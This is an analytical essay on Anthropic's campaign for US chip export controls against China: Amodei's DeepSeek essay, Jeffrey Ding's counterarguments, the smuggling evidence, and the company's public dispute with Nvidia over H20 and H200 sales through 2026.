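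The op-ed appeared online on 6 January 2025 and in print the next day. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Amodei therefore named China before R1 and the alarm that followed it. He may still have had DeepSeek in mind. It had released an earlier model, V3, in late December, and in February he told the podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year considered DeepSeek probably the most capable AI company in China. But the op-ed doesn't mention DeepSeek, and the change of government explains its timing more easily, since its advice was for the incoming Trump administration.

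Amodei and Pottinger argued that export controls had slowed China down, but that China was getting around them through shell companies that set up data centers in countries that could still buy American chips. They wanted those countries to receive the chips only if they promised not to help Chinese AI and their data centers met verifiable security standards. They expected most countries to accept these terms, because the best chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, were much weaker than Nvidia's, and they knew of no noteworthy cluster of Huawei chips outside China. They thought the next four years would matter most, because gains in AI would probably build on one another.

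### Why cheaper AI might need more chips

After R1 came out, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underneath R1. If a Chinese company could come close to the best American models for so little, the export controls might have failed, or chips might matter less than people had thought. Amodei argued in an essay on his website on 29 January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

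Amodei begins with three facts about how AI develops. The first is that a model improves fairly smoothly as its developer spends more on training it. This pattern, known as the scaling laws, was behind Anthropic's founding bet. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

The second is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, which he calls shifting the curve. If an idea doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40 percent of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says every frontier lab regularly finds small improvements of this kind, sometimes finds one that doubles efficiency, and very occasionally finds one that multiplies it by ten. He says companies usually respond by spending more instead of buying fewer chips, because a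 smarter model is worth so much to them that they put all the savings into training one.

The third, shifting the paradigm, is that companies occasionally find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reasoning its way to correct answers in subjects like mathematics and coding. This stage was so new that raising the spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model.

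Amodei used this last point to play down R1. DeepSeek had added the second stage to V3, probably very cheaply, and had more or less reproduced OpenAI's o1. He predicted that once everyone was spending hundreds of millions or billions on the second stage, it would "rapidly cease to be true" that several companies could do this. That prediction has not held up well. In May 2026 the American company Perplexity was offering its subscribers a reasoning model from another Chinese startup, Moonshot AI, and Chinese labs were still only months behind the American ones.

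### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation. He credited DeepSeek with impressive engineering, especially in how the model stores what it has already read and in "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. But he denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's".

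Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so after 9 to 12 months a model as good as Sonnet should cost 3 to 4 times less. He put V3 about 2x behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet even without any progress in efficiency. Multiplying the two factors gives 6 to 8. Amodei used the top of that range, so on the existing trend V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

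If Sonnet cost less than $48 million, eight times V3's $6 million, DeepSeek did no better than the trend. "A few" tens of millions suggests that Sonnet did cost less. If it cost $30 million, for instance, V3 was only five times cheaper. Amodei also thought 2x was generous to DeepSeek, and if V3 was further behind than that, it should have been cheaper still.

The weak point in Amodei's argument is his estimate that costs fall fourfold a year, which he calls a guess. His team's 2020 paper measured a 1.68-fold yearly gain from better algorithms alone. At that rate, a model of V3's quality should have cost about 3.4 times less than Sonnet after a full year, or roughly $9 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. DeepSeek's $6 million would then be a third below the trend. Amodei had reasons to choose a higher number, since progress had probably sped up and the old figure left out hardware and other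 savings. If Sonnet cost $30 million, he is right as long as costs fell at least 2.5-fold that year, which seems quite likely. But outsiders cannot check the calculation without Sonnet's actual cost, which he declined to give.

Amodei's other correction, about DeepSeek's costs, is better supported. Gregory Allen likewise told the House science committee that DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers only the final pretraining run, not the failed attempts, the research or the chips themselves. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which Amodei estimated cost about $1 billion. He guessed that the number of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. On that estimate, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's.

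Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had spent a good deal less money to produce a model close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older. That lag appears to be the time between training Sonnet and training V3. Since he says V3 was still worse than Sonnet, the true lag would have been somewhat longer. He was also comparing a competitor's model with his own company's product, Claude, which he describes in the essay as extremely good at coding and as having a well-designed way of talking to people.

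### One powerful country or two

The rest of the essay uses this to argue for export controls. Amodei expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then, but he thought China could neither make good enough chips itself nor smuggle in enough. A trade worth $1 billion can be hidden, he wrote, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder, and a million chips may also be physically hard to smuggle. He therefore considered well-enforced controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

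If China does get the chips, Amodei expects a bipolar world in which both the United States and China have powerful AI. He doubts the balance would last. Even with AI of equal quality, he thinks China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses. Since it also has a large industrial base, it might pull far ahead of other countries, in AI and in everything else.

Amodei argues that if China does not get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a while. He calls this a unipolar world. Because AI can eventually help build better AI, these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He adds in a footnote that he does not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance.

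Amodei also had to explain why DeepSeek had done so well under controls that he said were working. He pointed to its chips, reportedly a mix of three kinds. The H100 had always been illegal to sell to China, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled in. The H800 was legal until October 2023. The H20, which is weaker for training but good for running models, was still legal, and he wanted it banned. He argued that without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s.

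This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the policy hard to prove wrong. If DeepSeek had done badly, supporters of the controls would have credited them, and when it did well, Amodei concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. The essay also fits awkwardly with the op-ed, which had quoted a Chinese chief executive's complaint about the chip embargo as evidence that the controls worked. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. His best answer is a prediction, in another footnote, that the controls will greatly widen the gap with the next generation of clusters.

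Amodei also denied that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek had innovated. Brookings, a think tank, published the opposing view that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls had directly led Chinese companies to train AI more efficiently. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs had resorted to clever engineering because they lacked compute. Scarcity probably did push Chinese engineers toward efficiency, but this weakens Amodei's case less than it seems to, since American labs can use the same techniques on many more chips.

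### The chips that reached China

The CSIS paper agreed that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in the early controls, and that controls could still work, but only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable Chinese alternative. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on whether each condition was being met.

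Amodei was right about Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's strongest chip delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. China cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that these chips need. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in Tennessee.

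Amodei was less right about smuggling, which he had thought would be hard to hide at a scale of $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on indictments and on reporters' accounts of China's gray market, and it assumes that investigators miss most of the trade. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. At the prices in that case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion, although the trade was spread across many sellers and two years.

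Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's total compute, implying that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By that estimate, China literally had its "millions of chips" before 2026 began. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. And according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American company Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

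Amodei's threshold was poor because the compute needed to compete keeps rising. His larger claim, that controls would leave China far behind in chips, has proved more accurate. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, even though Washington loosened some of its rules after he wrote. But if Chinese labs can stay within months of American ones with a small fraction of the compute, chips may be less decisive than he expected.

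Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay in other countries. American rules generally allow this, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include it. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised the practice, Amodei said it worried him less for the moment because a cloud company can cut off a customer immediately. He admitted that the customer keeps any model it has already trained, and he thought the practice would have to stop, at least on a large scale.

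### Always two years away

The essay's argument depends heavily on its predicted dates for powerful AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the US government, slightly more cautiously, that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the scaling approach, offered to bet $100,000 against Amodei's dates.

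Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most developed objection to the January essay. He wrote a rebuttal at the time and quoted it in a May 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which criticizes a later Anthropic paper. Ding had worked on AI governance since 2017 and had kept hearing that human-level AI was two years away. He joked that it is "always two years away from being two years away". He noted that the newer paper described the world of 2028 and wondered what had happened to 2026.

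The joke is a little unfair. Amodei's range extended to the end of 2027, and a scenario set in 2028 does not necessarily mean that he had moved the date. As of December 2026, the forecast has a year left and looks less far-fetched than when he made it, because AI has improved so much since.

But Ding's better reason for asking about dates is that the drawbacks of export controls take time to appear. The controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and to arrange supply chains beyond the reach of later controls. If AI transforms national power within two years, these drawbacks will come too late to matter. If it takes ten years or more, the United States may have used up its best means of pressure before then. Ding and Amodei agree that China will eventually make good chips, so much of their disagreement about the controls is over how soon AI will transform national power.

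Ding also distinguishes between inventing a technology and putting it to use. His historical research found that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through economies and armies, because organizations had to change how they worked. He expects AI to be similar, even if it helps to build itself. His example is a team of three engineers at OpenAI that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes, and they had to redefine their jobs. Ding asks how long the same adjustment would take in an entire economy.

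A reader commented on the newsletter that Ding was still too quick to dismiss the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself. That does seem to be the weakest part of his argument. The AI that Amodei describes could do much of the reorganizing itself, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory. But an army with such an AI would still have to buy equipment, train its soldiers and learn to trust a new system.

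### Military use in China

Amodei gave no evidence for his claim that China would devote more of its AI to military purposes, and said only that it "seems likely". The claim matters a great deal to his argument because, without it, two countries with equal AI might balance each other, and the bipolar world would be much less frightening.

Ding disagrees. He argues that China is better at inventing technology than at adopting it, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". In a forthcoming study of how well countries share technology, facilities and staff between their armed forces and civilian industry, he finds China well behind the United States, despite Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion".

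Ding (2023) had made the wider case to the Senate intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. In 2018, American firms' average rate of cloud computing adoption was more than double that of Chinese firms. Ding also split a global innovation index into measures of invention and measures of adoption. China's average rank on invention was 13.8, close behind the United States at 11.9, but its average rank on adoption was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

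Some of those figures were already old in 2023, and newer evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese people and businesses were taking up AI quickly in almost every field. But according to Microsoft figures cited by The Wire China, only 16.3 percent of people in China used generative AI in 2025, a low rate for a country with so many good models. Ding acknowledged in 2023 that China does well with consumer products such as mobile payments, so a rapid change in Chinese factories and offices would count against his argument far more than large numbers of people installing AI tools on their laptops.

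Ding's testimony has two larger limits. He told the senators that it had "less bearing" on military power, where inventing something first may matter more. He also repeated a judgment he had made with two colleagues that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months", but less than two years later Amodei put the gap at 7 to 10 months. Ding may have been right that Chinese companies adopt AI slowly while underestimating how quickly Chinese labs build it.

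On balance, Ding's argument is stronger, because he offers evidence and Amodei offers none. But Ding's measures do not cover everything Amodei had in mind. A country that makes very large numbers of drones and ships might get more military value from the same AI, even if its offices are slow to move to the cloud.

### What a two-year lead is for

In the January essay, Amodei does not mention using an American lead to make AI safer, which had been his main reason for chip controls in his Senate testimony. He gave that reason again a week later in the ChinaTalk interview, which Schneider published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He was answering Schneider, who had pointed out that people worried about AI safety, including Amodei, had warned against racing for years, and asked how he had come to support export controls.

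Amodei replied that a close race would leave neither country free to slow down. Opponents of AI regulation say that China will jump ahead if America slows itself, and he called that argument "absolutely correct." (Ding had told the Senate in 2023 that such claims "do not hold water".) A country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding back its adversary. If export controls gave the United States a two-year lead, it might spend six months of that making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He said this was only a guess and might not work.

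He also said that he had long thought it important to keep the United States ahead of China, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". He had asked for an American lead in his 2023 Senate testimony, which makes the first claim believable, and again in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The second claim is therefore true only if he meant that he was naming China for the first time.

The interview and the essay differ on what the lead could achieve. In the essay, Amodei wrote that the allies might hold a "commanding and long-lasting lead". On ChinaTalk he said a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible, partly because foreign spies would eventually steal the models. He hoped the United States would use that time to negotiate some form of international governance from a position of strength. "The plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries," he said, and he doubted that crushing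 them would work anyway. Other countries could more easily live with this more modest plan. But it would require the United States to give up some of its advantage while it still has one, and he did not explain why an American government would do so.

Schneider asked whether the race to the top could include China, and Amodei thought it could not. He argued that Western companies all answer to laws, and that even the threat of a law can make a careless company behave better. He saw "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China, with no authority above the two governments. He favored trying to cooperate, but he understood that American officials had found little interest on the Chinese side, and he guessed that agreements might make things 10 percent safer. He thought only truly compelling evidence that AI endangered everyone could change that, and he told people who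 wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

### DeepSeek's engineers and their government

In the essay, Amodei writes that he does not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seem like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He is concerned that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government" that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and that would be far less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. He names the CCP once near the beginning and otherwise refers to China.

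He told ChinaTalk that he was worried about China's form of government and had nothing against the country or its people. He said his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous 10 or 15 years. He hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company. Failing that, he wanted them to take safety seriously. When Anthropic tested whether models would provide dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tried and had no blocks at all against providing it.

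DeepSeek was also a commercial competitor. Amodei said in the essay that he would not discuss whether it threatened companies like Anthropic, but in the interview he called it "a new competitor" and said that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models. He said that whether DeepSeek could keep making such models depended on how many chips it could get. The export controls he recommended for national security would therefore also hold back a new competitor to his own company. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the choice he offered as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

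Schneider joked that the interview would not go viral in China, but several accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, published full translations, including the parts about export controls. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translated a Chinese AI engineer's blunt response to the essay. The engineer thought that controls might change the pace of the competition, but that America would not monopolize AI and China would not be locked out of it.

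## Anthropic's lobbying for tighter chip controls and its dispute with Nvidia

Five weeks after the essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic began formally asking the government for export controls. On 6 March 2025 it responded to the White House's request for public comment on what the AI Action Plan should contain. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) listed Anthropic among the first technology companies to publish a proposal. By the end of the year Anthropic had also sent the Commerce Department a long comment and testified to the Senate. Its main opponent was another American company, Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling chips to China.

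### The March 2025 submission

Anthropic made four main requests about chips. The first was to control the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules and which Amodei had already wanted to ban in January. Anthropic now added that a chip that generates text quickly helps train a better model, even if it is worse than the H100 at pretraining, because a model generates many attempted answers during reinforcement learning.

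Second, Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. They would promise to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Third, Anthropic wanted a lower limit on orders that needed no review. Buyers in most countries could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Fourth, it wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. It proposed no figure for the limit or the money.

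Anthropic mostly wrote of "adversaries" and "asymmetric state competitors", but it named China as the destination of smuggled chips and as a country trying to build "powerful dual-use AI systems", which have both civilian and military uses. It also made requests that would have made sense even without China, such as government testing of AI models and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

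### The rule on exports by country

The 1,700-chip limit came from the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, mostly defends the rule. Anthropic repeated its requests about the limit, the agreements and the enforcement money. It also proposed loosening the rule by letting countries in the middle tier qualify for more chips if their data centers were secure. Above all, it opposed any pause, because Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips. They had received $12 billion worth of H20s in 2024 and ordered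 $16 billion worth more before the government restricted the chip in April.

Anthropic now used stronger language about China than Amodei had in January, when he wrote only that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. The company called the rule essential to "winning strategic competition with China" and wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

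Anthropic's evidence that the controls were working was weaker than its tone suggested. It cited an Epoch AI analysis of the compute used to train Chinese models. That compute grew very fast from 2019 to 2021, then about threefold a year, compared with fivefold for American labs. But the slowdown began in late 2021, and the US did not restrict AI chips until October 2022, so the controls may have prolonged the slowdown but cannot have started it.

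Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the chip embargo his company's main constraint. This is good evidence, since he had little reason to praise American policy. He had also said that Chinese labs might need two to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. In a blog post the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic presented this as an effect of the chip restrictions. As quoted in the longer comment, though, Liang was describing Chinese labs' less efficient use of compute and data, which worsens the effects of a chip shortage but was not caused by it.

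### Baby bumps and live lobsters

The same post started the public quarrel with Nvidia. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about how people smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

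Both stories were true, but neither involved the kind of hardware that trains frontier models. According to TechSpot, a woman tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly, and in 2023 Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 "computer display cards" and 617 pounds of lobsters. The Intel processors were made for ordinary computers. Nvidia had a point that nobody could carry a rack of AI servers that way.

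One of the less sensational examples in Anthropic's comment is also weak. It describes 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, that went to China through a South Korean company. That comes to about $226 a chip, while the H100s in the same document cost more than $23,000 each.

Anthropic was nevertheless right that large-scale smuggling was going on. It also cited a case in Singapore involving $390 million worth of servers, and more cases followed. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Fortune (2026) described a growing list of prosecutions. In one, according to court records, an alleged conspirator assured another that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

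On 3 December 2026, nineteen months after the dispute began, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was occurring: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

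### Chhabra's testimony

On 2 December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee on East Asia. He had coordinated technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, but told the senators that the administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. The main point of his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), was that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP close the gap in AI.

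The word "controllable" matters because Chhabra thought China was ahead in much else. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Its manufacturing and defense industries were more than twice as large as America's, and it produced far more science and engineering graduates. Washington could do little about these advantages, but it could still withhold chips and tools.

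He made four requests:

1. The government should keep Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest, away from China, and refuse to sell anything close to them, including the H200.
2. Allies should match American restrictions on chipmaking tools. The restrictions should cover whole countries as well as every advanced Chinese chip plant and toolmaker, and should stop the supply of parts and repairs. American plants should not use Chinese tools.
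3. Companies with headquarters in China should not be able to rent advanced chips in other countries or use frontier American models remotely.
4. The United States and its allies should agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI", starting with tests before release and published results.

The second request was the main addition to Anthropic's March proposals, which had listed chipmaking tools among the things export controls should cover but gave specifics only for chips. Chhabra considered tools the more lasting means of pressure, because smugglers can move finished chips, while a full set of factory equipment is exceptionally hard to replace with Chinese versions.

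Anthropic had written about "China" in April, but Chhabra named the CCP more than thirty times and said the party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies. He called the competition "a contest between systems of government, not peoples" and said Anthropic had no quarrel with China as a nation. His third request would still apply to every company headquartered in China, whatever its owners thought of the party, because, he said, Chinese law can compel any of them to cooperate with the army and the intelligence services.

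### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration reversed itself more than once. In April 2025, a month after Anthropic's first request, it required a license for the H20, though there is no evidence that the request caused this. In May it dropped the Diffusion Rule just before the rule was due to take effect. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it told Nvidia in July that H20 shipments could resume. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but said that strict export controls were still a crucial next step.

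Some members of Congress tried to put tighter controls into law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text. On 4 December, two days after Chhabra testified, Pete Ricketts, the subcommittee's chair, and Chris Coons, its senior Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. It would have barred the government for 30 months from licensing sales to China of any chip more advanced than those China could already buy.

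Four days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Justice Department revealed the $160 million smuggling case the same day, so the government was prosecuting people for smuggling a chip it had just decided to allow (The Wire China, 2026). Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States, which collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Amodei later compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

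For months, almost no H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing was also restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. The American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

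In November 2026 American policy moved back toward what Anthropic had asked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the controls by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers anywhere now need a license for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exporters also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers the chip part of Chhabra's third request and restores some of the country limits that the administration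 had dropped in 2025.

Two days before that, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly away, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported doubts about whether the licensing arrangement would survive.

By December the Senate was pressing for stricter enforcement. Ricketts, who had chaired the hearing at which Chhabra spoke, called for subpoenaing Nvidia's board members. The Banking Committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

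### Huawei and the closed market

Nvidia put less weight on smuggling than on its argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers. Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that American chip companies were "being pushed out of China, the world's largest market". He said the Diffusion Rule would drive them out of other countries too, and that Huawei was already building AI data centers in some of those countries.

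Huang's argument applies well to bans on selling chips such as the H20 and H200, but hardly at all to bans on chipmaking tools such as lithography machines. A chip ban gives Huawei customers, because Chinese AI companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's chips must smuggle or rent them, or buy Chinese ones. Banning the tools limits how many chips Huawei can supply to those customers.

Some evidence supports it. By the time the first H200s reached China, James reported, Chinese chips had taken over the domestic market. Controls can also prompt the buying they are meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's own comment, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 46 percent in 2023, to $27.4 billion, as buyers stocked up ahead of new restrictions. Anthropic concluded from this that governments should announce controls and enforce them immediately.

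However, China had been investing in its own chips for more than a decade, since before the controls began. Beijing also held back the H200 after Washington allowed its sale to China, which suggests that China would have kept developing its own chips even if it could legally buy American ones. Huang could fairly answer that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to depend on American suppliers.

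Chhabra told the senators that Chinese factories still had trouble making chips of the 7-nanometer generation or better at scale, because they could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In Anthropic's comparison, Huawei's newest chip in 2025 was about two and a half times as fast as its 2019 model, while Nvidia's 2024 chip was eight times as fast as its 2020 model and more than three times as fast as Huawei's new one. China has so much spare electricity that it could partly compensate by running many more of its slower chips, if its factories could make enough of them.

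Chhabra probably overstated the gap. He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that the United States likely produced a hundred times as many, which would put China's output of computing power at about 0.25 percent of America's. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 allows for a much higher share, though China is far behind on either figure.

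Controls have probably made Chinese companies more eager to buy Chinese chips and Chinese factories less able to make them. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody can observe a Chinese chip industry that never faced controls, but so far the second seems to have been larger. That supports the request about chipmaking tools that Anthropic added in December 2025 better than it supports the company's earlier requests about chips.

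### Keeping developers on American hardware

AI developers write their software for a particular company's chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. Nvidia's supporters argued that Chinese developers who kept using its chips would keep improving software for American hardware, while those who were cut off would do the same work for Huawei. In 2025, Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

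Anthropic accepted part of this. In its April comment, it counted software as an American advantage and cited a report that DeepSeek thought Chinese chips and software were years from being a viable alternative. But it considered the software advantage "less durable and harder to protect" than the one in chips.

Chhabra took up the word "addiction" in his testimony, saying that the CCP would tolerate only other nations' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected Beijing to buy American chips only until Chinese ones were good enough. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he said foreign suppliers had filled the gaps in Chinese companies' technology until those companies were strong enough to crowd them out. He too wanted the world to use American technology, but as a complete package of American models running on American chips in American data centers. Anthropic would have models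 to sell as part of that package.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China partly support both sides. They came to $2.4 billion in one quarter, not far below the $3 billion a quarter that Chinese companies had spent on H20s in 2024, so many Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's hardware. But the Chinese government rationed how much of it they could have.

### Two interested companies

Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company."

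Anthropic did stand to gain from tighter controls, which could bring it more chips as well as weaker Chinese competitors. In its April comment, it wrote that American labs could not get enough chips, and that there were too few chips and too little power equipment to build data centers both at home and abroad. Caps on foreign buyers would therefore leave more for American labs, including Anthropic. The comment describes this as a way to keep AI infrastructure in America and doesn't mention that Anthropic would be one of the buyers.

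Nvidia's interest was at least as plain, since it was defending billions of dollars a year in sales. By December 2026 senators of both parties were accusing its CEO, Jensen Huang, of acting on that interest. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. Each company profits from the policy it recommends, so their motives are little help in judging which of them is right.

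Nvidia sold chips to both American and Chinese labs. It was not a state rival of the United States or mainly a competitor of Anthropic, which had business reasons to stay on good terms with it. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying cloud computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. Two weeks later Chhabra asked the Senate to keep Nvidia from selling the H200 to China.

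## The July 2025 staff memo on taking Gulf money

In July 2025, four months before the Nvidia deal, Dario Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, two monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Like Nvidia, these potential investors had interests that fitted badly with Anthropic's politics. Amodei had spent the first half of the year arguing that authoritarian governments must not get ahead in AI, and he expected people to notice the conflict.

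### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

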